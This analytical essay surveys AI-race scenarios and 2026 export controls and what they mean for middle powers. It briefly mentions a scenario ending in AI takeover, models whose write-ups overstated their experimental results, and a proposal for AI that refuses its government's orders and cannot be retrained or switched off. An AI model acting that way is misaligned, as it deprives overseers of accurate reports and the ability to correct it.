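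In the model, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by acting later. If the lead comes from investment and wide use of AI, the follower can delay or prevent the leader's dominance, but it can do little once an intelligence explosion is under way. If the leader's income were a hundred times the follower's, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in ten.

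*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models diffusion in a way that can also be applied to countries outside the race. A follower advances through its own research and by absorbing a fixed fraction of its gap with the leader each month. Suppose a country such as Portugal does no frontier research but absorbs 5 per cent of the gap each month. If the leader advances at a steady pace, Portugal eventually settles 20 months behind, because at that distance it absorbs each month exactly what the leader adds. If the leader then doubles its pace, Portugal eventually settles 20 months behind again, but the gap in capability is twice as large. Faster progress by the leader could therefore leave a country defenceless even if its rate of absorption had been adequate before.

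### What the leader is trying to win

Diffusion also depends on what the leader chooses to sell. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (published by AI Frontiers in July 2025 under a different title), Anton Leicht writes that Washington and Beijing have not settled what winning the AI race would mean. He describes three competing ideas of winning, each with different consequences for other countries.

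| Idea of winning | What the leader does with its AI | What another country needs |
|---|---|---|
| Military superiority | Shares it with a few trusted partners | To be indispensable and good at preventing leaks |
| Economic superiority | Sells as much of it as possible | Enough income to keep buying |
| A sphere of influence | Trades access for exclusive deals | Resources or factories, and a willingness to turn down the rival |

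In the military case, Leicht expects middle powers to need a patron, as in the Vassal's Wager, though he is more hopeful about what they could do to earn its support. They could become so important to the patron's supply chains or alliances that abandoning them would do it too much harm. They would also have to guard their data centres and enforce export controls. Countries that failed would be left with outdated AI.

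A leader that wanted economic superiority would treat AI more like oil. Leicht considers this the fairest and perhaps the most stable of the possibilities, and thinks some countries could deal with both superpowers, as India often does. Poor countries would still be in trouble, because many hope to move into skilled digital work, which AI may disrupt more than any other kind.

The hardest case for middle powers is when the superpowers make different choices about access to their models. If the US restricted access to the best models while China sold slightly worse ones cheaply, a country like Brazil could save a lot of money by choosing the Chinese models. But it would regret that choice if the American models later proved essential to its security.

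Leicht expects leaders to be more secretive if AI is more useful for war than for business, if the best models stay well ahead of those anyone can get, and if advanced chips stay scarce. Davidson's argument that American AI needs foreign factories points towards selling. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that AI will have overwhelming military uses, which points towards secrecy.

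### A plan for staying in the game

In 2026 Forethought published an essay on how middle powers might keep their position. Its advice is almost the opposite of the Vassal's Wager. Middle powers should help the US beat China, but only in return for continued access to the best AI, including military technology. If the US refuses, they should be willing to turn to China and sell it their chips and chip-making equipment. The author admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today.

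The first stage of the essay's plan is for countries to keep as much economic and military power as possible during the intelligence explosion. They could host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies once they go public, and use AI so widely that cutting them off would cost its suppliers a lot of money. The essay also recommends that they build factories, robots and batteries, and that those with nuclear weapons make sure they could still retaliate after an attack. It doesn't recommend that countries try to build frontier AI themselves.

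Access alone might be enough to keep middle powers rich. This depends on how much of the gain from AI goes to AI companies, and how much of the rest arises outside the US. Suppose, for illustration, that American AI companies keep 30 per cent of the gain and that 70 per cent of the remainder arises abroad. Other countries then get 49 per cent of the total. If one company had a monopoly and kept 80 per cent, they would get only 14 per cent. Middle powers therefore have a strong interest in competition between American AI companies, which they could support by buying from several of them.

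The US could break a promise to give allies access to its AI once it had superintelligence and no longer needed foreign chips. Forethought suggests giving allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the US broke its word. The idea comes from the group that proposed mutually assured compute destruction for the US and China. It would be much riskier for a country such as the Netherlands, because using the switch would destroy the AI the country wanted and would be an attack on a nuclear power.

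The second stage is a back-up in case the US becomes dominant anyway. Middle powers would first ask for a pause. They would also demand that superintelligence be built to refuse to attack them or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty, even on American orders. The US could still outgrow them economically. Their citizens might be very rich and free from American interference, but their countries would have little importance in the world.

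In the optimistic case, the US would give up only the ability to take control of other nations, which may not be an important American goal. In return, other countries would cooperate and leave its data centres alone, and the US could still become as rich as it liked.

The pessimistic case is that a binding promise would require the US to hand permanent power to AI, because otherwise a later government could retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. The essay admits that handing over power this way might seem insane to Americans. The promise would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems working together could ever overpower the AI that made it. The essay compares this judgment to predicting who would win a civil war.

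The author thinks a gradual version is more realistic, in which control passes step by step to AI that refuses to crush other countries. Middle powers could begin by asking to see the rules that govern the AI the US government uses, and arguing that military AI should obey international law. These are modest requests, and a country could make them while the US still needs its help.

The author, who lives in Britain and admits to being biased, also considers whether strong middle powers would be good for the world. They would prevent a political failure in one country from becoming a global one, and might press the US and China to slow down. But a world with more powers could have more wars and more reckless competition, and biological weapons could be harder to control.

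### Military power and diffusion

In all these models, a third country loses influence once the leader no longer needs it. They differ on what could prevent that, including whether a nuclear arsenal would. If Fearon is right that such weapons would survive superintelligence, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is wrong about overwhelming military power, and Britain and France are much safer than it suggests. Davidson's argument would be unaffected, because a country that is impossible to conquer can still shrink to a tiny fraction of the world economy.

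The models disagree more about whether the leader's technology will spread. In the Vassal's Wager, the leader's research speeds up so much that other countries cannot copy it fast enough to keep up. Davidson expects a good deal of technology to spread unless a government works hard to prevent it, and in Leicht's economic case the leader wants to sell. If technology spreads, South Korea can protect itself by keeping its factories competitive and buying AI from several companies. If it does not, those factories will give South Korea some bargaining power for a few years, which it would need to use to obtain a binding promise or an agreement that stops the race.

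## The assumptions that decide the outcome

Whether South Korea can rely on its factories or must quickly get a binding promise depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check. Four of them account for most of the differences between the scenarios: that the lead grows, that the leader can and will ration access, that other countries hold nothing the leader needs, and that the leader's aims are known. Few authors state all four, so some entries in the table are inferences from their stories.

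| Scenario | Does the lead grow? | Does the leader ration access? | What does it need from others? | What does it want? | Outcome for other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Yes, within months | Yes | Almost nothing | Left open, then mostly generous | Protectorate |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Yes, within months | Yes | Land for robot factories | Victory, until the AIs take over | Shared catastrophe |
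| Laine, to 2027 | Hardly | No, open models are available | Customers | Profit | No close match |
| *Europe 2031* | The value of computing power grows | Yes, from 2029 | ASML, until it has a stockpile | Profit and control | Rationed access, then a forced choice |
| Aschenbrenner, close allies | Yes | Not for them | Talent, chips and industry | Security | Perhaps a share in decisions |
| Amodei's coalition, outsiders | Yes | It trades access for support | Political support | Generosity and the spread of democracy | Protection and access without a vote |
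| Plan A | No, by agreement | Jointly with China | Chip factories and compliance | Safety | Access without a vote |
| Draft treaty | No, large training runs stop | Jointly with China | Compliance | Safety | Rationed access |
| RAND's coalition of democracies | Over its adversaries | Not for allies | The chip supply chain | Security | Access, with some say over the rules |
| RAND's "The New '90s" | Yes | Yes | Very little | Security | Rationed access |
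| The Vassal's Wager | Yes | Yes | Supplies, for a few years | Unknown | Protectorate at best |
| CFG's "A bright winter" | No | No | Customers | Profit | No close match |

Allies do best where the leader still needs them, as in RAND's coalition and Aschenbrenner's inner circle. Plan A is an exception. The US and China need Taiwan's chip factories, but because they act together, Taiwan cannot play one off against the other.

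### How fast the leader pulls away

Aschenbrenner's scenario, *AI 2027* and the Vassal's Wager all depend on the leader's advantage growing. If the lead stays small, a country that loses access to the best model can get one as good from another supplier within months, so the leader's goodwill matters much less.

The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, currently trail the best public American models by some months. The lead could be growing even if the lag is short, because more progress happens in three months when research speeds up. But if the leader had begun to pull away for good, the lag should be getting longer, because a slower follower takes more and more time to reach each point the leader has passed. So far the lag has shortened, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Kaltheuner.

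That comparison covers only released models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the real lag is longer by however long they hold a model back. If they held one back for six months, a three-month lag would be nine months.

Falling costs help followers too. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a country that can spend only a hundredth as much as the US could afford the same performance a little under two years after the US. Some costs have fallen much faster, such as that of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test, which fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within eighteen months.

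A hospital in Nairobi benefits every time AI gets cheaper, however advanced American AI is by then. But an air force needs AI about as good as its opponent's, and the opponent's costs are falling too. Cheaper AI therefore does more to prevent poverty than to prevent subordination.

The growing lead also depends on AI taking over AI research. Epoch AI tested whether it can in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which asked two models to invent a training method to match a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior exposure to the human method, so their scores are hard to interpret.

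This is good evidence that those two models could not have driven an intelligence explosion by themselves, but it is weak evidence about 2028, because new models appear every few weeks and AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research. A lead can also grow without an explosion, through the feedback from use and investment that Sytsma models.

### From better AI to military power

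A large lead in AI might bring only a modest lead in war. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the gains from being first are easy to overstate. Weisiger considers two advantages that AGI would have over human commanders: better and faster decisions.

Better decisions give only a limited advantage, because a sensible opponent is unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one of them. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfectly intelligent attacker meets a prepared defence half the time. Weisiger cites the German conquest of France in 1940, which could have ended with the German forces encircled if the Allies had understood the plan sooner. AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could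 still fail.

Speed matters more, since fast drone swarms could overwhelm local defences. But war uses up machines, and opponents adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and netting against drones. An army that relied on AGI would need a constant supply of new equipment, so its factories would limit what it could do. This part of the argument would be weaker if Aschenbrenner's robot factories multiplied as fast as he expects, because they would loosen that limit.

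Nuclear weapons are a separate obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers from RAND and Perry World House, Fearon argues that no state could rely on AGI to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. One reason is that nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Even with a 98 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 warheads, an attacker would face a one-in-three chance that at least one survived. That calculation treats the warheads as independent, but a flaw in the command system might disable all of them at once. Fearon's countermeasures include keeping such systems off any network.

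Britain and France have nuclear weapons, so they should find this more reassuring than Ghana does. Weisiger expects the gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't to widen further, and cites how badly Iraq's army fared against the US. But the US failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan despite its military strength. A country without nuclear weapons might be easy to defeat but hard to rule, unless AI surveillance and robot police made occupation much cheaper.

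Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. The American government acted on such a belief in June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

Nearly every scenario with a bad outcome for allies assumes that the leader is able and willing to cut off their access. If it could not, Europe's 2029 crisis in *Europe 2031* would not happen, and the American offers to allies in the AI Futures Project's later scenario would be worth little.

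On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

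The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The directive was legally a licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new features. First, the Commerce Department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. Second, it required a licence for every foreigner in the world, relying partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government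 had exceeded its powers.

For two weeks, the ban applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese army laboratory. It also covered the British staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The British government asked for an exemption, and Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

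*Europe 2031* came out one day before the letter. New Statesman (2026) wrote that the timing made it look prescient. The actual directive was cruder than the fictional one and had no tiers.

On 26 June a second letter allowed selected "trusted partners", all of them American, to use Mythos. It also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The department withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, after eighteen days. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* also records that date. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that a licence was "no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

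In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Foreign users therefore regained access to the models with no assurance of keeping it, and none of their governments was a party to the agreement.

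The episode shows that the US can cut off its allies. According to S&P Global (2026), an official told Congress that one department did it in an afternoon, with no review by other agencies. It is less clear whether the US could sustain a cutoff. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal as a sign that such a ban is hard to maintain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. If so, lasting rationing depends on the first assumption, because the leader must be well ahead of every other supplier.

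But the June ban also hurt Americans unusually badly, because they lost the models too. A company able to check its users' identities could exclude foreigners and keep its American customers, so a second ban might meet much less resistance in Washington than the first.

### What happened after the ban

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes how little companies understood about the list of trusted partners.

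In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

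In *AI 2027*, a loophole in a company's promise shuts out the British testers. In reality, a US government request was enough to shut them out, though the administration had reportedly dropped it by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Two days later, the American framework for new models was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

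The US also has reasons to sell its AI abroad. Its 2025 AI strategy aims to spread American systems around the world. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the June directive worked against this aim by confirming foreigners' distrust. Once the controls ended, Anthropic could resume its plan to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

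Scenarios that depict rationing with fixed quotas and stable tiers may be too orderly. In 2026, allies gained and lost access within weeks. For a hospital or a bank, this could be worse than a small but reliable quota, which it can plan around.

### Tiers for chips and a draft from Beijing

The US had already tried an orderly system in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule on the diffusion of AI. The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and France, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most countries were in the middle group, with a default limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each up to 2027. A data centre with that many chips would draw about 70 megawatts, while *Europe 2031* counts the largest blocs'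 computing power in gigawatts.

The rule treated close partners unevenly. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first group. Poland, which borders Russia and Ukraine and has bought many American weapons, was in the second, as were Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Big American cloud companies could get general permission to build abroad, but could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. *Europe 2031* seems to echo the one-quarter limit when it restricts second-tier countries to 25 per cent of frontier use, though it moves France and Germany down a tier.

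The rule also restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Just Security notes, but not those of models that anyone could download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion. A middle-group country would have had less hardware but free use of open models.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The United Arab Emirates, which had been in the middle group, joined Stargate that same month, having gained more access from the change of president than from any treaty.

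Chip controls have since returned in a narrower form. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop restricted countries from using data centres in third countries to rent chips they cannot buy. The rule also requires licences for five additional countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A country that hosts data centres for foreign customers must now worry about who those customers are.

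Several scenarios rely on China's open models to keep other states supplied, but Chinese export controls could limit that supply. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

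The June directive blocked foreigners from using a US model over the internet, while the Chinese draft would allow that kind of use but control the transfer of the model itself. A Brazilian ministry could still use a Chinese system, but perhaps only on servers that a Chinese company can switch off. It would keep any models it has already downloaded, and the simplified licences may let it download new ones.

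An essay in Just Security casts doubt on the future of chokepoints of this kind. It argues that controlling access made sense when the only frontier was American, which is becoming less true. Open-weight models trail the best models by only a short time, which supports the argument for now. The argument would fail if both powers restricted their best models at once, as they do in *Europe 2031*.

### How quickly the leader could replace its suppliers

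*AI 2027* can leave other countries out of its plot because its leader hardly depends on them. In reality, the AI industry depends on a few foreign suppliers. The suppliers' governments have leverage only as long as the leader would lose more from a cut-off than it would gain by waiting.

Taiwan could hurt the US soonest by stopping deliveries of new chips, although the chips already in data centres would keep working. In the forecast behind *Europe 2031*, the world's AI computing power grows by about 65 per cent a year. If the US planned to grow its computing power at that rate and got all its new chips from Taiwan, a year without deliveries would leave it with about 60 per cent of what it had planned, and two years would leave it with 37 per cent. That loss would be severe in a close race but bearable if the leader's AI were already improving itself.

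Taiwan's position is slowly weakening. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona and has said about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity will eventually be there. A factory takes several years to build and staff, so the US could reduce its dependence by the early 2030s but not by next year. Taiwan also cannot easily use its leverage, because it relies on American protection against China.

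ASML's leverage would take effect more slowly, but ASML is harder to replace. Factories that already have its EUV machines can keep running without new ones, so a ban on sales would mainly delay the next generation of factories. A refusal to service existing machines would have an effect sooner, as parts wore out. ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV research into machines fit for mass production. If AI made the same work five times as fast, a rival would still need about four years.

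The Dutch government can't freely use ASML as leverage, though. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could also stop production. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, so a joint Dutch and German position would be harder for Washington to overcome than a Dutch one. But neither country could supply the light sources.

South Korea's leverage is weaker than its market share suggests. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, but the third large producer, Micron, is American. Micron could not replace both Korean companies quickly, and it makes much of its memory in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore. With subsidies and a few years, however, it could expand production in the US. South Korea can probably get good terms for its memory now, but it should not count on the US still needing it in a decade.

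All these estimates assume that factories take about as long to build as they do today. Robots that could build factories would shorten construction, and by then the leader might have enough chips to wait for them. Supply-chain leverage is therefore most useful before an intelligence explosion, when governments are least convinced that they need it.

Other assets remain useful as leverage for longer because no factory can reproduce them. The US relies on a base in Greenland for missile warning and on a ground station at Pine Gap in Australia for satellite intelligence. Land and electricity for data centres are more widely available, so a host country can charge for them only until another offers better terms. Critical minerals fall in between, since new mines and refineries take years to build but many countries have suitable deposits.

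### Pax Silica and the "bridge powers"

Suppliers would have more influence if they bargained together, but the main group they have joined, Pax Silica, is a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments signed up in late June 2026, while the ban on Anthropic's models was still in force. They promised to cooperate on supplies when withholding that promise might have gained them access to the models.

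The advantages of joining are commercial. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). In November the US and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

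Cooperation of this kind could weaken a supplier as well as strengthen it, because a survey of fragile supply chains would also show Washington which of its supplies depend on a single ally and where it needs a second source. A supplier would do better to ask for something in return, such as a notice period before any new ban on models. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that partners should take part in setting controls instead of having controls imposed on them.

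A more ambitious proposal is for "bridge powers", technically advanced countries other than the US and China, to build a frontier model together. The model would not need to be the best in the world. If it were six months behind the American one, a ban would set its owners back six months rather than leave them with nothing. Having their own model might also bring them better offers from Washington, as the rival supplier does in the AI Futures Project's later scenario.

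The bridge powers would struggle to get enough computing power. Plan A uses an estimate that all countries other than the US and China have 12 per cent of the world total. If the bridge powers pooled half of that, they would have 6 per cent, less than a third of what the leading company has in *AI 2027*. They would also need American-designed chips, which the US government could refuse to license. The group could respond by withholding ASML's machines and Korean memory chips, but only if the Dutch and Korean governments were willing to risk their own industries to get France or Canada access.

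Europe has built a joint challenger before. Airbus, founded in 1970, first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. It succeeded because its governments kept funding it for decades and because aircraft technology changed slowly enough for a latecomer to catch up. A joint AI model would need equally patient funding in an industry where the leading models change every few weeks.

A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments are settling on a mixture of joining Pax Silica, working with American suppliers where they can and building their own systems where they can't. This would limit how much Washington could take away with one letter, though it would not make them independent.

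### The leader's motives

A host country loses its leverage if the leading state is willing to take what it needs. Greenland, for example, is useful to the US whoever governs it, and President Trump has repeatedly said he wants to acquire it. The last assumption is therefore about what the leading state wants, and most scenarios make it without arguing for it.

Each scenario could give the leader a different motive without changing the technology. Plan A stipulates that the US makes good choices. Amodei's coalition wants to spread prosperity and democracy. The government in "The New '90s" fears misuse, and the president in "White Flag Festival" wants markets and obedience. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the ruling committee leaves its aims towards foreigners mostly undecided, but foreigners end up rich anyway.

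The motive a scenario gives the leading state matters because each motive calls for a different response from other countries. If the leader is generous, a poor country should tell it what it lacks and prepare its hospitals and schools to use AI. If the leader is worried about security, South Korea could reassure it with well-guarded data centres and strict export controls. If the leader wants domination, neither response would help much, since both would give it better knowledge of the country and more control over its systems. The country would instead need allies, a fallback supplier or a nuclear deterrent.

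Governments cannot easily tell these motives apart. The US justified the June directive on national security grounds, but a government that wanted leverage over Europe could have sent the same directive and given the same reason. On the day the controls ended, the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Some European lawmakers instead saw a "kill switch". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats the affair as a case of AI access becoming a national security matter.

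The US record since 2025 does not fit any single motive. Washington wanted to sell AI to the whole world, then stopped all foreigners from using two models, then restored their access. Axios describes US policy towards allies as transactional, with partners valued for how much they help the US win the AI race. This suggests that an ally's treatment will change with its usefulness, rather than follow from generosity or a drive to dominate.

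Treating the leading state as a single actor with one aim is also misleading. The Commerce Department issued the November chip rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it. Anthropic opposed the June directive and wanted its foreign customers back. Policy can also change with the president, as the fate of the 2025 chip rule shows. *AI 2027* takes place within one presidential term, so it can reasonably keep the same people in power. Plan A lasts ten years and would have to survive at least two presidential elections, in which foreigners cannot vote.

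Others see AI as an ordinary technological race, in which the leader's motives matter little, as they did with electricity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades, because people and organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) finds that countries rose in past industrial revolutions more by spreading new technologies throughout their economies than by inventing them first. On this view, Denmark should worry less about American intentions than about training engineers and reorganising its firms.

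Both works are mainly about adoption, so the rapid progress in AI since they appeared does not refute them. They would be wrong if AI could handle its own adoption, running firms and building factories without waiting for people to learn how. The June ban is less of a problem for them than it seems, because governments have often tried to stop ordinary technologies from spreading abroad.

Britain forbade skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway, and in 1790 his machines began spinning cotton in Rhode Island, nineteen years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England. The United States could fall that far behind without lasting harm, but if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, even a two-year lag would be dangerous for Japan.

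## What the scenarios leave out

The story in *AI 2027* never mentions Japan, which has a great deal at stake in an AI race. It also leaves out France, Germany, South Korea and Pakistan. The table shows which non-leading states appear in four of the best-known works and what happens to them.

| Work | Non-leading states it names | Do they change events? | Does the text follow them once the lead is settled? |
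|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Britain, India, Israel, Russia and Taiwan; others only in groups | No | Only in groups |
| *AI 2040* | Canada and Mongolia, as hosts of data centres | Hardly | Only as a group, with 45 per cent of computing power by 2040 |
| *Europe 2031* | More than a dozen, mostly European | Yes, but they change only Europe's course | Until March 2031, just before Europe must choose a side |
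| RAND's eight scenarios | Japan, Russia and Taiwan; others only in groups | Allied cooperation makes one scenario possible | No |

The check covers the story of *AI 2027*, including both endings, the storyline of *Europe 2031*, and RAND's eight scenarios, including the assumptions listed under each. A government counts as changing events if a later event in the plot depends on its actions. The entries for *AI 2040* are based on the AI Futures Project's announcement and on accounts by Astral Codex Ten, Rodriguez and Cox, and Forethought, so the scenario itself may mention more countries in passing than the entries list.

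*AI 2027* mentions India and Israel once each, in the same sentence. Russia gets the most attention. It spreads propaganda against AI in the US, joins the summits that demand a pause, and hints at countermeasures. In an appendix it also tries to steal Agent-2, but fails because it started too late. Nothing later in the story depends on any of this. In RAND's set, Britain and South Korea appear only in the commentary, where Britain serves as a historical example.

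Research on AI and war often has the same narrow focus. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), the existing literature "almost ubiquitously" concentrates on conflict between great powers, because such wars seem the most likely route to catastrophe.

### Why the stories follow so few governments

The foreword to *AI 2027* does not discuss the choice of characters, but the method it describes suggests a defence. The scenario was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next. A story written this way has to follow the people who decide the next step, and if they are all in Washington, San Francisco and Beijing, a chapter set in Delhi would only slow it down.

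Lack of space only partly explains these omissions. *AI 2027* breaks down the 50 American officials who know about Agent-2 by agency, including five from the AI safety institute, but mentions Africa in only one sentence, alongside the Middle East and South America. It evidently assumes that these regions would not matter. That may be right, but the story cannot test the assumption, because the governments it leaves out never get a chance to act.

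Pavel and colleagues are more open about this problem. They interviewed mainly AI experts and warn that any blind spots these experts had may have carried over into the scenarios.

### Nuclear powers outside the race

In *AI 2027*, nuclear deterrence mostly concerns the US and China. The weapons that Agent-5 might design in the race ending include a fleet of perhaps a few thousand undersea drones, which would follow enemy nuclear submarines and destroy them all at once. Britain keeps its entire nuclear force on four submarines, usually with one on patrol. A fleet built to find Chinese submarines could probably find the British one too.

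Britain might trust the US not to use such drones against it, but Russia would not. Russia has thousands of warheads and would have good reason to threaten war before the drones were ready. A treaty between the US and China would not remove that threat unless it also protected Russia's deterrent. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Russia and China threaten a nuclear response, and the crisis ends in arms control. Leaving Russia passive in *AI 2027* therefore has a large effect on the plot.

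India and Pakistan could cause a crisis that neither the US nor China wanted. Kempkey and colleagues consider their rivalry especially risky now that, for the first time, the two countries have great-power patrons on opposite sides. If the US gave India an AI that could locate Pakistan's missiles, Pakistan might put them on alert or ask China for similar help. The US might then withhold the system from India to keep the peace, even if it wanted India as a partner. None of the four works discusses rationing AI for this reason.

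France and Britain would also be in different positions, because France makes its own missiles while Britain draws its Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US. An American government that wanted to put pressure on Britain could threaten its missile supply as well as its access to AI.

### Bases, treaties and smaller wars

NATO does not appear in the story of *AI 2027* or in RAND's eight scenarios, although its members have promised to defend one another and many of them host American forces. In *AI 2027*, the US and China move military forces around Taiwan in February 2027. Many of the nearest American bases are in Japan, and under a 1960 agreement the US must consult the Japanese government before launching combat operations from them. Japan could ask for access to OpenBrain's models in return for its consent. It might still get nothing, since it needs American protection from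 China, but the request would come at an awkward moment for the US.

Alliances can also drag the leading state into a war. Kempkey and colleagues call this "alliance entrapment" and give the South China Sea as one place where it could happen. They break down the risk into four factors:

Risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers × share of those that escalate × share that nobody defuses

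They do not put numbers on these factors, but invented ones show how the formula works. In 2024, 61 active conflicts involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Suppose 5 per cent of them drew in great powers on opposing sides each year, 10 per cent of those began to escalate, and diplomats defused nine out of ten of those. A great-power war would then occur about once every 33 years. If faster weapons left less time to negotiate and diplomats defused only eight out of ten, the risk would double.

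The superpowers never fought each other directly during the Cold War, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. They do not estimate the risk of great-power war from other causes, so their work cannot show how much smaller wars add to the total risk. Their conclusions also depend on capable AI reaching smaller states and armed groups. If it does, a dispute between the Philippines and China could end the American lead in a way that none of the four works describes.

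### Allies who disagree

In *AI 2027*, America's "foreign allies are outraged" after the leak, as though they all had the same interests. But Britain already had some access to Agent-3 as a Five Eyes member, so it would have something to lose by joining the protest and might even defend the US at the European summits. Japan had no access, so it would not have this reason to hold back. Such a split would help explain why the summits achieve nothing.

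Voters could divide the allies further. *AI 2027* repeatedly reports OpenBrain's approval rating, describes a protest by 10,000 people in Washington and covers a US presidential election, but it has nothing similar about voters in allied countries. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, a month before the scenario describes America's allies as out of the loop, and Poland is due to elect a parliament that autumn, around the time of the leak.

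A government that had accepted dependence on American AI might lose such an election to a party that wanted to close American data centres or bases. Voters who feared for their jobs might equally choose a party that would give the US whatever it asked for in return for access to that AI. *Europe 2031* covers these pressures much better, since it shows leaders holding back for fear of their voters.

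### If China led

China clearly leads in only one of the futures in the four works, RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage", which discusses rulers more than the people they govern. In *AI 2027* China only briefly catches up with the US, and in *Europe 2031* it remains second.

Pavel and colleagues imagine surveillance that lets authoritarian governments identify dissidents with almost perfect accuracy. AI might also give autocrats the honest advice they rarely get from frightened subordinates. A president in Africa or Latin America who accepted Chinese systems would be much safer from a popular uprising. Citizens would find it harder to remove a bad government, however much Chinese investment the country received.

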